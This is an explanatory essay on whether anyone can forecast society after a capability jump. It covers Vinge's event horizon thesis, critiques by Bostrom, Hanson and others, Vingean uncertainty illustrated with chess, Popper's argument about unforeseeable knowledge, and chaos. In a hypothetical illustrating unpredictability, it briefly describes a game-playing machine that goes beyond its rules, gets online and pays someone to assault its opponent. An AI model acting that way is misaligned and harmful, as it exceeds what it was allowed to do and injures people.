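# Can society predict what follows a transformative jump in technology?

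## The question and the different things "predict" can mean

Technological forecasting is the attempt to work out in advance what people will be able to build and how it will change their lives. Most of its methods assume that relationships that have held for some time, such as those between income and family size or between a fuel's price and how much of it people burn, will continue to hold. Some technologies may change society so much that these relationships break down, and it is then unclear whether anyone living before the change can say much about the world after it. Most writing on this problem concerns intelligent machines, but the problem is older, and a case without computers is the easiest place to start.

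Suppose a friend asked a well-read London merchant in 1750 to describe Britain in 1900. The merchant knew the steam engine as a way to pump water out of mines. Most Britons lived in the countryside, and hardly any news travelled faster than a horse or a ship. By 1900, most Britons lived in towns, trains crossed the country in a day, and a telegram could cross the Atlantic in minutes.

Whether someone in 1750 could have predicted the world of 1900 depends on what counts as a prediction. Requiring him to name the locomotive and the telegraph is too strict, since probably nobody alive then could have done it. He could have said that people in 1900 would still buy and sell for money, that governments would still tax trade, and that nobody would live to be two hundred. These forecasts would have been correct, and they could have been useful to a man endowing a school to last 150 years, who would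 want to know whether money and taxes would still exist. He could also have said that if engines ever became cheap enough to drive mills, towns would grow up near the coal. That forecast is more interesting and broadly correct, even though he would have had no idea whether engines would become that cheap.

A *capability jump* separates the merchant's Britain from that of 1900. This is a rise in what technology can do that is large and fast enough to change how society itself changes. Industrialisation made sustained growth and constant invention normal, so the pace of later change no longer resembled what had gone before, whereas a better plough only raises a harvest. The *post-transition future* is the state of the world after a capability jump has had its main effects. A *regime* is a period in which the relationships a forecaster relies on hold steady.

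World population is a simple example of a regime that ended. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more inventions, and more inventions feed more people. Population L then grows at a rate proportional to its square, L′(t) = kL(t)², so the percentage growth rate rises with population and the curve climbs towards infinity at a definite date. Actual population growth departed from this kind of path in the 1970s. The equation was useful for describing growth before then, even though population could never become infinite. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity" for the coming of superhuman intelligence, used it in a similar sense. His *Talk for Accelerating Change* (Vinge, 2005) describes a singularity as a place where "some regularity property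 is lost", which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

A jump can happen without accelerating progress. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. People barely notice differences among machines far below their own level but notice small differences near it, so they see a long stagnation and then a leap. The leap counts as a capability jump if it changes society enough, whatever the shape of the curve.

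Writers on AI often use *transformative AI* to mean AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and *superintelligence* to mean a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted wisdom and social skills among those tasks and left open what the mind runs on, so a drug-enhanced brain or a large computer network could qualify. Transformative AI does not require superintelligence, since a very large number of machines of ordinary human ability might transform an economy.

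### When a jump comes, and what follows it

People often conflate the question of when a capability jump will happen with the question of what will follow it. Bostrom addresses both in his essay. He put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50 per cent, and he also asked what would motivate such minds and whether they would all reach the same conclusions on scientific and philosophical questions. People who can answer one kind of question well may not be able to answer the other. A seismologist can describe what a large earthquake would do to a city without knowing in which decade it will strike, and anyone can give the date of an election years ahead without knowing who will win.

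The economist Robin Hanson thought that Vinge's critics and admirers disagreed mostly about timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he wrote that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible within a billion years. If so, two people could agree about the far future and still disagree completely about Vinge.

The physicist Michael Nielsen separated the questions with a formula. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, wrote the probability of a singularity within about a century as

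p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Here A is the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence within 100 years, B is such machines rapidly raising their own intelligence far past the human level, and C is the resulting transformation of the world. With each factor at one half, the product is one eighth. Much of the argument about dates sits in p(A). Someone who puts p(A) at 0.05 and someone who puts it at 0.9 can still argue usefully about p(C|B), because both are then asking what would happen if the machines did arrive. (The formula works only if C cannot happen without B, or B without A. A transformation by some other route would need a term of its own.)

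The aftermath of a jump cannot be fully separated from its timing, since a jump during a war may leave behind a different world from one in peacetime. How much this matters depends on a question Sandberg raises about transitions in which small units merge into a larger organised whole, as single cells once did to form animals. He asks whether such transitions are convergent, with similar circumstances leading to similar forms of organisation, or divergent. If they converge, a forecaster can describe the aftermath while knowing little about the route, but if they diverge, small facts about when and where the jump begins could decide a great deal. This report is about the aftermath and considers dates only where they alter it.

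### Three claims in one word

The many meanings of "singularity" make this question harder to discuss. Sandberg lists nine, from exponential growth to progress that becomes infinite, and only one of them is a point beyond which people cannot predict. The word was ambiguous from the beginning. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs, as people know them, could not continue. But human affairs could end in their present form even if people could predict what would replace them.

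Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Bostrom's comment pulled apart three claims that the word had been carrying together:

- Verticality: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create minds far beyond their own.
- Unpredictability: nobody living before the change can know what the world will be like after it.

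Bostrom was not sure that Unpredictability would hold even if Verticality and Superintelligence were both true, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had written it into the definition. Unpredictability does not follow from the other two. An economy that doubles every year is changing very fast, but anyone can work out that it will be about a thousand times larger in ten years if the doubling continues. A mind can be far cleverer than the people watching it and still want something they know about. Unpredictability does not require either condition, since the weather is already hard to predict a month ahead. To get from fast change and superior minds to an unknowable future, one needs a further premise, for instance that a lesser mind can foresee nothing of what a greater one will bring about. That premise may be right, but the argument depends mostly on it.

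Unpredictability is also a stronger claim than it sounds. As Bostrom read it, people know little about the post-transition future and cannot come to know more. Anyone who accepts this in full has no reason to try to steer a jump towards a good outcome, because nobody could tell where present actions would lead. This consequence does not make the claim false, but it does make it reasonable to ask for an argument. Bostrom had already written in his essay that the thesis that people can know nothing about these matters needs defending like any other philosophical thesis.

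This thesis is usually called the *event horizon thesis*, after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. The strong form is that people before a capability jump can know nothing about the world after it, and the weak form is that they can know much less than usual. The two forms need different evidence, but writers shift between them. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) summarized his position in terms close to the weak form, writing that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that he liked speculating about the post-human world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

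### From single outcomes to exclusions

Forecasts differ in how specific they are. The most demanding kind names a single outcome, such as "in 1900 Britain will have a railway from London to Edinburgh." Such a forecast is wrong if any detail is wrong, and any description of a whole society contains many details.

A probability distribution is a less demanding kind of prediction, because the merchant doesn't have to choose a single outcome. He might list several ranges for the British population in 1900 and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. But he still has to think of the possibilities and weigh them against each other, which is hard for someone facing inventions he has never imagined.

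A conditional forecast gives the probability of one outcome on the assumption that some other event happens, so he can leave part of that work undone. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that towns will grow near the coal if engines become cheap, and he thinks there is an even chance that they will. The overall probability of coal towns is then between 40 and 90 per cent, depending on what would happen without cheap engines, which he has not considered. If he cannot put a figure on cheap engines either, the overall probability could be anything, but his conditional forecast would be no worse. Formal models often yield forecasts of this sort. Sandberg describes one that Rein Taagepera built in 1979 to link population, technology and non-renewable resources. Growth in the model is explosive at first, then depends on which limit the system reaches first. If resources run short, population levels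 off and probably falls. If recycling takes hold in time, the explosive growth continues for a while. If the population becomes large while resources remain, it grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The weakest kind of prediction only excludes some outcomes. The merchant who says that nobody in 1900 will be two hundred years old has told his friend very little about life in 1900, but he has ruled out one possibility. A forecaster with a full probability distribution over how events might combine can derive conditional forecasts and exclusions from it, but can't derive the distribution from a handful of exclusions. So a forecaster who can't produce a full distribution may still be able to make weaker predictions. Bostrom made a related point about the search for extraterrestrial life. He wrote that the answer to a large question can be no more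 certain than its least certain part, and that for the same reason one may get firm answers to some of the parts while having no hope of answering the whole.

### Unequal odds and calibration

Nielsen, in his comment for Hanson's discussion, set the bar for prediction low on this scale. He defined a future as predictable to the extent that we do not give all the possibilities equal probability. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the information available before the vote justified a very high probability that he would.

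On this definition, predictability comes in degrees and can be measured. Eight equally likely outcomes carry three bits of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ruling out four of the eight outcomes and leaving the rest equally likely reduces the uncertainty to two bits, so being able to exclude outcomes is already a degree of predictability. The strong form of the event horizon thesis is that nobody before a jump has any good reason to depart from equal odds. The weak form is that the odds are much closer to equal than usual.

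Giving equal odds to "all the possibilities" requires a fixed list of them, and after a capability jump the list itself is in doubt. If the merchant's list for 1900 is "monarchy" and "republic", equal odds give monarchy one half. If he splits "republic" into federal and unitary republics, monarchy drops to one third, though he has learned nothing new. Hanson and Dan Clemmensen debated this problem in July 1998. Hanson imagined an ancestor in 1898 assigning probabilities to future events. He held that a modern forecaster should do better, even with a broader distribution, because a broader distribution is more likely to leave a decent probability on the right answer. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, granted the point but found it "not very helpful". He argued that someone in 1898, such as Mark Twain, would have spread his probabilities over human futures and ignored those with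 superintelligence in them. Forecasters can partly address this by reserving some probability for "something not on this list", though it is hard to say how much.

A forecaster who gives unequal odds can still be confidently wrong, so the odds need to be checked against events. The usual check is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the things to which he gives a certain probability happen about that often. Suppose the merchant writes down twenty statements about 1900 and gives each a probability of 70 per cent. If about fourteen come true, he is well calibrated at that level. If only eight do, he was overconfident, and if nineteen do, he was underconfident. To be useful, forecasts must also give different odds to different statements. Someone who writes down ten statements and their ten opposites, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent, will be perfectly calibrated, since exactly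 half must come true, but will have given no information about which half.

The test also works best when the statements can fail independently. Twenty statements about life after a capability jump may all depend on the same assumption, such as one about who controls the new technology. If that assumption is wrong, many of the statements can fail together, and a score of eight out of twenty might reflect one mistake rather than twelve.

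People who have thought about the post-transition future disagree about how far it can be predicted in any of these senses. Vinge argues for a hard limit because people cannot foresee what minds better than their own will do. Others expect familiar patterns to break, and connect this fear with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. Some look for whatever stays fixed across a jump, such as physical law or the pressure of competition, in the spirit of Finney's (1998) remark that even ants can predict some things about people. Economists such as Hanson apply the theory of growth, wages and prices to a world in which machines can do the work. Still others doubt that there will be a sharp break and expect change to stay gradual enough for ordinary forecasting to keep up.

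## Vinge's argument that smarter minds make the future unknowable

In 1958, Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and electronic computing pioneer. Vinge (1993) quoted the recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge meant specifically the creation of minds greater than human. If such minds never came, he expected a golden age of powerful hardware and then an end to progress.

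Vinge had first met the problem as a fiction writer. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first amplified human. He once tried to write something similar, but the science fiction editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page in an online reference work on the theory of advanced AI, reproduces Vinge's account of the episode. The difficulty was partly practical, because an author has to think of any brilliant plan that a character produces.

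In his 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge extended this difficulty from one author to everybody. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected very fast change afterwards, based on how living things solve problems. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world, one generation at a time, while humans can ask "what if?" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the lower animals. Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were already meeting "an opaque wall across the future". They could once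 place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used "event horizon" differently in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), to mean a point of no return. He wrote that humanity was already past it. People can pass such a point and still see much of what lies ahead, and Altman went on to describe what he expected of the 2030s.

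### The strong argument and its best case

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, separated a core claim from a strong claim in Vinge's position. The core claim is that humans have been the smartest minds on Earth for a hundred thousand years, that technology will soon change this, and that the result will be far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after that point is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky was describing a school to which he did not belong, and his summary is sharper than anything in Vinge's paper. It corresponds to the strong form of the event horizon thesis, and one can set it out like this:

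1. To predict a mind's choices, a forecaster must be at least as capable as that mind.
2. After the capability jump, superintelligent minds will make the choices that drive events.
3. No human forecaster is as capable as a superintelligence, so none can predict those choices.
4. A forecaster who cannot predict the choices that drive events cannot predict the events.
5. So no human forecaster can predict what happens after the jump.

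Yudkowsky's summary goes straight from the choices to the future. The fourth line is an addition, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The opening premise rests on an argument about copying. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always know where it will move. The same reasoning seems to apply outside chess. Someone who could foresee every decision of a brilliant general or investor could match their results by making the same decisions.

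Vinge's comparison with goldfish suggests a wider gap. A goldfish on an office desk may know that food falls from above, but it has no idea of the salary that pays for the food, or of the lease that runs out in March, after which its bowl will go to another building. It cannot conceive of an office move, let alone estimate the odds of one. In the mailing-list thread to which Clemmensen contributed, one participant took this to be Vinge's real worry. On this reading, people in 1798 who could not say how 1898 would turn out faced an ordinary failure of prediction, whereas Vinge's horizon was an inability to imagine the possibilities at all.

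The size of the gap depends on the kind of superintelligence that arrives. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would also think in better ways. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of experience. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

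Vinge also doubted that human concepts would still apply. Hanson's 1998 comment collects several of his remarks on this (it now appears in a printed version of the discussion credited to the novelist David Brin and others). Posthumans, Vinge's word for the beings that would come after people, might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the size of a self might grow and shrink. Good and evil as people know them apply to separate minds joined by slow links such as speech. If minds stop being separate, questions such as how many people there will be, or what each of them will own, may have no answer. This seems the strongest part of Vinge's argument, since more computing power would not help a forecaster who had the wrong concepts.

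### How far the premises hold

The copying argument is sound, but it does not fully support the premise that rests on it. First, it applies only in domains too rich for people to play perfectly already. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this condition in its statement of the idea. At noughts and crosses, for example, no intelligence can do better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, and that person can foresee its play. This exception matters little for forecasting societies, because nobody has ever known the best action in every social situation.

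A reader of the same page raised a different objection, that people could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program by hand. They could if they had enough time, but checking a billion chess positions at one per second would take about 32 years, and Deep Blue could look at billions. So the premise has to be about what a forecaster can foresee unaided and before the event. In any case, nobody living before a capability jump has a superintelligence's program to work through.

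The more serious gap is that the copying argument shows only that a weaker mind cannot predict *every* choice of a stronger one, which leaves open how many it can predict. If Deep Blue can deliver checkmate on its next move, a beginner who spots the mate knows roughly what is coming, and if it has only one legal move, everyone knows what it will play. Predicting these moves doesn't make the beginner a champion, because the other moves decide the game. A superintelligence might also face many decisions in which even people can easily see that one option is best.

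Vinge's argument also assumes that superintelligent minds will drive events. He expected the human race to lose its central role, in a passage that the philosopher Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. More was less sure in his 1998 comment for Hanson's discussion. He argued that a superfast human-like mind would still need the cooperation of slower minds, and would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought people would notice little difference in the world if there were only a few such minds. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected that anyone who raced ahead would still have to protect their physical necessities from everybody else. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

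He conceded more to Nielsen, who had compared people's relation to superhuman machines with that of bacteria to people. Humans have never dominated bacteria, and Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might share the same territory in a similar way. People might not even recognise superhumans as intelligent, and might take them for another force of nature. These replies weaken the premise but do little to make forecasting easier. A superintelligence that decided only a tenth of what happened could still upset forecasts about the rest without intending to, much as a disease can upset a harvest.

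### Whether people could understand greater minds

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison was wrong. In his 1998 comment, he questioned whether comprehension follows a single ranking of creatures by intelligence, with each unable to understand anything much above it. Theories of language, logic and computation instead draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Humans are general systems and goldfish are not. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, not because people are a certain number of steps above them. Some very stupid computer programs, by contrast, can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail.

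Hanson admitted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to doubt that people could develop them or follow an explanation. People had learned a great deal about quantum computers in just a few years of serious work. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things and manage systems that no single member could. Hanson therefore expected no sharp limit to how far people can see ahead, writing that vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

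Hanson's *Incomprehensible Minds* (July 1998), a post, spelled out what the view that superhuman minds are incomprehensible would imply. The sciences of mind have concepts for comparing the minds of people, animals and computers, and one could use them to describe many possible minds and ask which would be worth building. If the view is right, this work is futile, because it must miss the concepts that matter most. Older researchers also complain that each new generation reinvents the same ideas under new names. On this view, this happens because the important ideas lie beyond human minds.

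Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that people could never understand a superintelligence, but weaker against the claim that they cannot *foresee* what one will do. Understanding something after an explanation is much easier than thinking of it beforehand, and nobody from after the transition is here to explain. Understanding can also come too late. The mailing-list participant who described Vinge's horizon compared this to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day. The old chip eventually breaks a code, but by then the code is no longer in use.

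In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged that September, Finney challenged the comparison by asking what small creatures can predict. Insects may understand nothing in the human sense, he argued, but their instincts still embody a model of the world, which should be judged by whether it works on humans in its own terms. In a butterfly's model, a person is a large animal to avoid, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, the model is right. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have prospered around humans for a very long time with models no richer than this. People might likewise predict the simpler parts of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly all of the thought behind it.

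The example also shows that such a prediction may be of little use. Keeping away from large animals saves a butterfly from a net, but not from insecticide or the ploughing of its meadow, which have nothing to do with human size, the one feature it tracks. The goldfish comparison does not prove total ignorance, but it still supports the milder claim that a lesser mind gets a few things right and misses much of what decides its fate.

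Bostrom distinguished two senses in which the post-transition future could be "incomprehensible". People may be unable to grasp what living in it would be like. Even if they knew that its inhabitants would fill the universe with bliss, they could not imagine how that bliss feels. Posthumans could be as far beyond people in this respect as people are beyond goldfish. But he argued that people could still usefully predict much of how posthumans behave, just as a man who has never felt labour pains can predict when women will ask for pain relief.

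### The mental block and Vinge's answer

Bostrom and Hanson also objected to the idea's effect on the people who held it. Bostrom wrote that making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity "does tend to create a mental block". Hanson also used the phrase "mental block", and wrote that the label "unknowable" had kept a great many capable people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He added that many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked others for trying, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

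Vinge's claim could discourage thought and still be true. But if people stopped trying to forecast because they had heard it was impossible, the shortage of good forecasts does not show that good forecasts are impossible. Vinge's own paper is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that nothing can be known about the world after the transition. He guesses, for instance, that machines of roughly human ability would still have plenty of jobs to do inside larger systems. He also suggests that thinking about strong superhumanity would yield the *best* guesses, but nobody could tell better guesses from worse ones if nothing could be known about the subject.

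In his replies, Vinge conceded much to his critics. He noted that earlier critics had doubted machines could ever match humans, while the commentators of 1998 mostly attacked his claim about unknowability. He still found the mild form of that claim very credible. His intuition also still favoured the strong form, but he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones in a general way. Over the previous five or ten years, however, he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with a vastly larger apparatus working beneath it. Such a creature would be rather like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. He also wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

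Hanson accepted the milder wording in his reply to Vinge. He found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and granted that future technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from human ones. Nine days later, after another message from Vinge, he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed just to mean that big changes will come when superhumans do. This is a little unfair, since "less understandable" is more specific than "big", but it points to a real weakness in the milder claim Vinge had retreated to. Almost everyone can agree that a world with superintelligence would be harder to forecast than next year's wheat price, but agreeing on that doesn't help a forecaster work out how much harder, or in what respects.

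Vinge did give one reason to expect a larger loss of foresight than earlier inventions had caused. He expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee (or, he joked, a goldfish) and a human. Another participant, Michael Lorrey, had suggested that the singularity was only a horizon, which recedes as people approach it because they grow more capable on the way. Vinge agreed that anyone who became more than human would see it that way, but he kept the word "singularity" because of the size of the change. A child grows continuously from an embryo, he wrote, yet it seems odd to describe the child as an embryo whose horizon has widened. If he was right, people who stay as they are will reach a point beyond which they cannot foresee events, even if enhanced people never do.

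### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The rest of the strong argument assumes that if we can't predict the choices of smarter minds, we can't predict events either. Chess shows that this inference can fail, and Vinge came close to noticing the problem himself. He recalled saying that people in the post-transition world might be able to attain any goal that they could state and whose success they could measure. He accepted Nielsen's point that some clear goals are unattainable. Even with that qualification, his statement is a prediction about results that requires no idea of how anyone would achieve them.

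*Vingean uncertainty* means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being able to predict the result it will achieve. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, since otherwise they would have been as strong at chess as it was. But they knew its moves would tend to win games, because they had built it to search for winning positions.

Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary chess opponent. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a weak player has no idea which it will choose. He gives each a probability of 5 per cent, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the player gives for Deep Blue. His predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both programs, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

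A perfect reasoner could not hold both beliefs. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If the odds on the moves are the same for both opponents, then the odds on every possible game are the same, and so are the odds on who wins. But nobody can carry out that calculation. If Deep Blue had 20 moves to choose from on each of 40 turns, there would be 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², possible sequences of its moves alone. The weak player gives each move a 5 per cent chance because he can't work out which moves are good. He expects to lose because of what he knows about how Deep Blue chooses.

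A surprising move also affects the two beliefs differently. If RandomBlue makes a move that the player thought unlikely because it looked bad, the dice have probably landed on a bad move, and he can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it must have rated that move above all the alternatives, including the one the player thought best, so he has probably overlooked something and is in a worse position than he believed. An observer can therefore learn from a superior mind's actions without having predicted them.

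Chess ratings put numbers on the predictable part. Under the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player whose rating is d points above his opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player becomes less able to foresee the moves and more certain of the result. In the measure from the previous section, 20 equally likely moves carry about 4.3 bits of uncertainty. With an 800-point gap, and leaving draws aside, the result carries less than a tenth of a bit.

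So people can sometimes predict events without predicting the choices behind them. Defending the strong form of Vinge's argument requires showing that life after a capability jump differs from chess in ways that matter for prediction.

### Where chess stops helping

Predicting what smarter minds will do differs from predicting a chess game in several ways, and perhaps the most important is that their goal may be unknown. Everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks a program is equally likely to have been built to win or to lose on purpose. If the program is strong, one of the two results is nearly certain, but he doesn't know which, so he still has a full bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Raising the program's rating does not reduce that uncertainty. Greater ability makes the result depend more on the goal, so it can make prediction harder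 for a forecaster who does not know the goal.

An observer can sometimes learn about an agent's goal without being told. Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions have all had the same kind of consequence, one may guess that the agent is pursuing that consequence and expect more of the same. An observer may also recognise what something is designed to do without knowing its final purpose. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to carry power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. Both methods require observing the agent's actions or the things it has made, which a forecaster cannot do before the jump. How much people can know in advance about the goals of the minds they create is a separate question, discussed later with other things that might stay fixed.

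A chess player also faces only one opponent. If two programs were each rated 800 points above the best human, he could be almost certain of losing to either, but their expected score against each other would be 0.5, so he couldn't predict which would do better. A post-transition future may contain many powerful agents that want different things. A human observer could then predict from their skill that the weak will probably lose to the strong, but not which of the strong will win. Ratings are also based on past games, and a new kind of mind would have none.

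Finally, chess has fixed rules, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a machine playing noughts and crosses is part of a much larger world. It can therefore do things that would not appear on a list of every legal move. In the paper's example, the machine turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

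The same page compares this with the view from the eleventh century. Someone who wanted a cool house in 1050 could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls. He would not have seen from a drawing that an air conditioner was a good idea, because he did not know the facts that make it work. But if he had known that people a thousand years later would want cool houses and would be very good at getting what they wanted, he could have predicted that they would have them. Vingean uncertainty allows this kind of prediction. He could not have predicted the large cities that air conditioning helped make possible in the deserts of the American Southwest, because its inventors were not trying to create them.

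## Limits from undiscovered knowledge, chaos and forecasts that change events

The man in 1050 had the same kind of mind as the people who later invented the air conditioner, but he could not foresee it because he lacked their knowledge. Forecasts can therefore fail for lack of knowledge, even when no superhuman mind is involved. They can also fail because small measurement errors grow over time or because people react to the forecast.

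### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on missing knowledge in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was "historicism", his word for theories that claim to have found the laws of historical development and so to know which stage comes next. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
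2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's argument that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

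The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle. He then realises that by describing the wheel he has invented it, so nobody else is going to.

Popper accepted that his short argument was not a logical proof. He published a stricter argument in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To predict a result, it would first have to do the work that produces it. A fast machine might predict the results of a slow one, but the same limit applies to the two together, and to a society of researchers.

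An article in Mises Wire, an online economics magazine, identifies the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable as the key step in the argument. That claim seems right if predicting a discovery means stating its content. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that history is unpredictable, since a forecaster may not need the content. The example of the wheel makes the argument look stronger than it is, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. Someone can describe a pill that cures malaria without being able to make it. Similarly, for centuries before anyone built a working flying machine, people described what one would do without knowing how it would do it.

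Forecasting the rate of discovery requires even less knowledge of the discoveries themselves. A patent office hiring examiners for next year has to estimate how many applications will arrive, and it can do this without describing a single invention. Such an estimate usually extends a trend. Z. A. Jordan (1963) explained in *Philosophy and Ideology* that forecasts based on trends are unreliable because people do not know all the conditions a trend depends on, and so cannot say how long it will last. This is a good reason to doubt a forecast of the rate of invention fifty years ahead, but it differs from Popper's reason because it applies equally to trends that have nothing to do with knowledge, such as the spread of a weed.

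The effects of a discovery are harder to forecast than the rate of discovery, because they depend on what is discovered. If people can describe a discovery by its function, they can often make a conditional forecast. For example, if someone finds a very cheap way to store electricity, solar panels will become more valuable, whatever the battery's chemistry. Popper wrote that his argument was compatible with predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

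But some discoveries answer questions that nobody has asked. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896 while studying how certain minerals glow. A forecaster in 1890 who listed everything that might shape relations between the great powers in 1950 would not have included nuclear weapons. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch writes that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no view on how likely either was. Deutsch uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can yet know. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, counts any unconditional statement about the future as prophecy. The date of the next solar eclipse would be a prediction under Deutsch's definition but a prophecy under Turchin's, if his is taken literally.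 Deutsch's definition fits Popper's argument better, because an eclipse does not depend on what people are about to learn.

Popper limited his conclusion to the part of history that new knowledge can affect. During a capability jump that part is probably very large, so his argument is strongest there. It rules out a detailed, unconditional history of the post-transition future, but leaves room for conditional forecasts, rough estimates of the pace of change, and exclusions that hold whatever people discover. For instance, no medical discovery can raise the number of sixty-year-olds in 2066 above the number of people who were twenty in 2026. The argument therefore doesn't establish the strong form of the event horizon thesis, and how far it supports the weak form depends on how many of the important discoveries can't yet be described even by their function.

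### Chaos and the pinball table

A forecaster who knows all the relevant laws can still fail. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows this with a simplified pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces off the disks perfectly, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible.

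Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the edge faces in slightly different directions. The difference in direction is at least d/R (in radians). Reflection doubles it, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them has grown to at least

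d′ = (2L/R) × d.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the middle of the next disk, the other misses it.

Better equipment extends the forecast only a little. If a launcher places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error exceeds the radius of a disk after the fourth bounce. A launcher a thousand times more precise delays this only until the eighth, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and so grows a thousandfold in a little over four. Quantum mechanics eventually prevents even these gains. Fixing the ball's position more tightly than the width of an atom makes its velocity less certain,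 which spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces, so this limit, unlike Vinge's, does not depend on the gap between the forecaster and a smarter mind.

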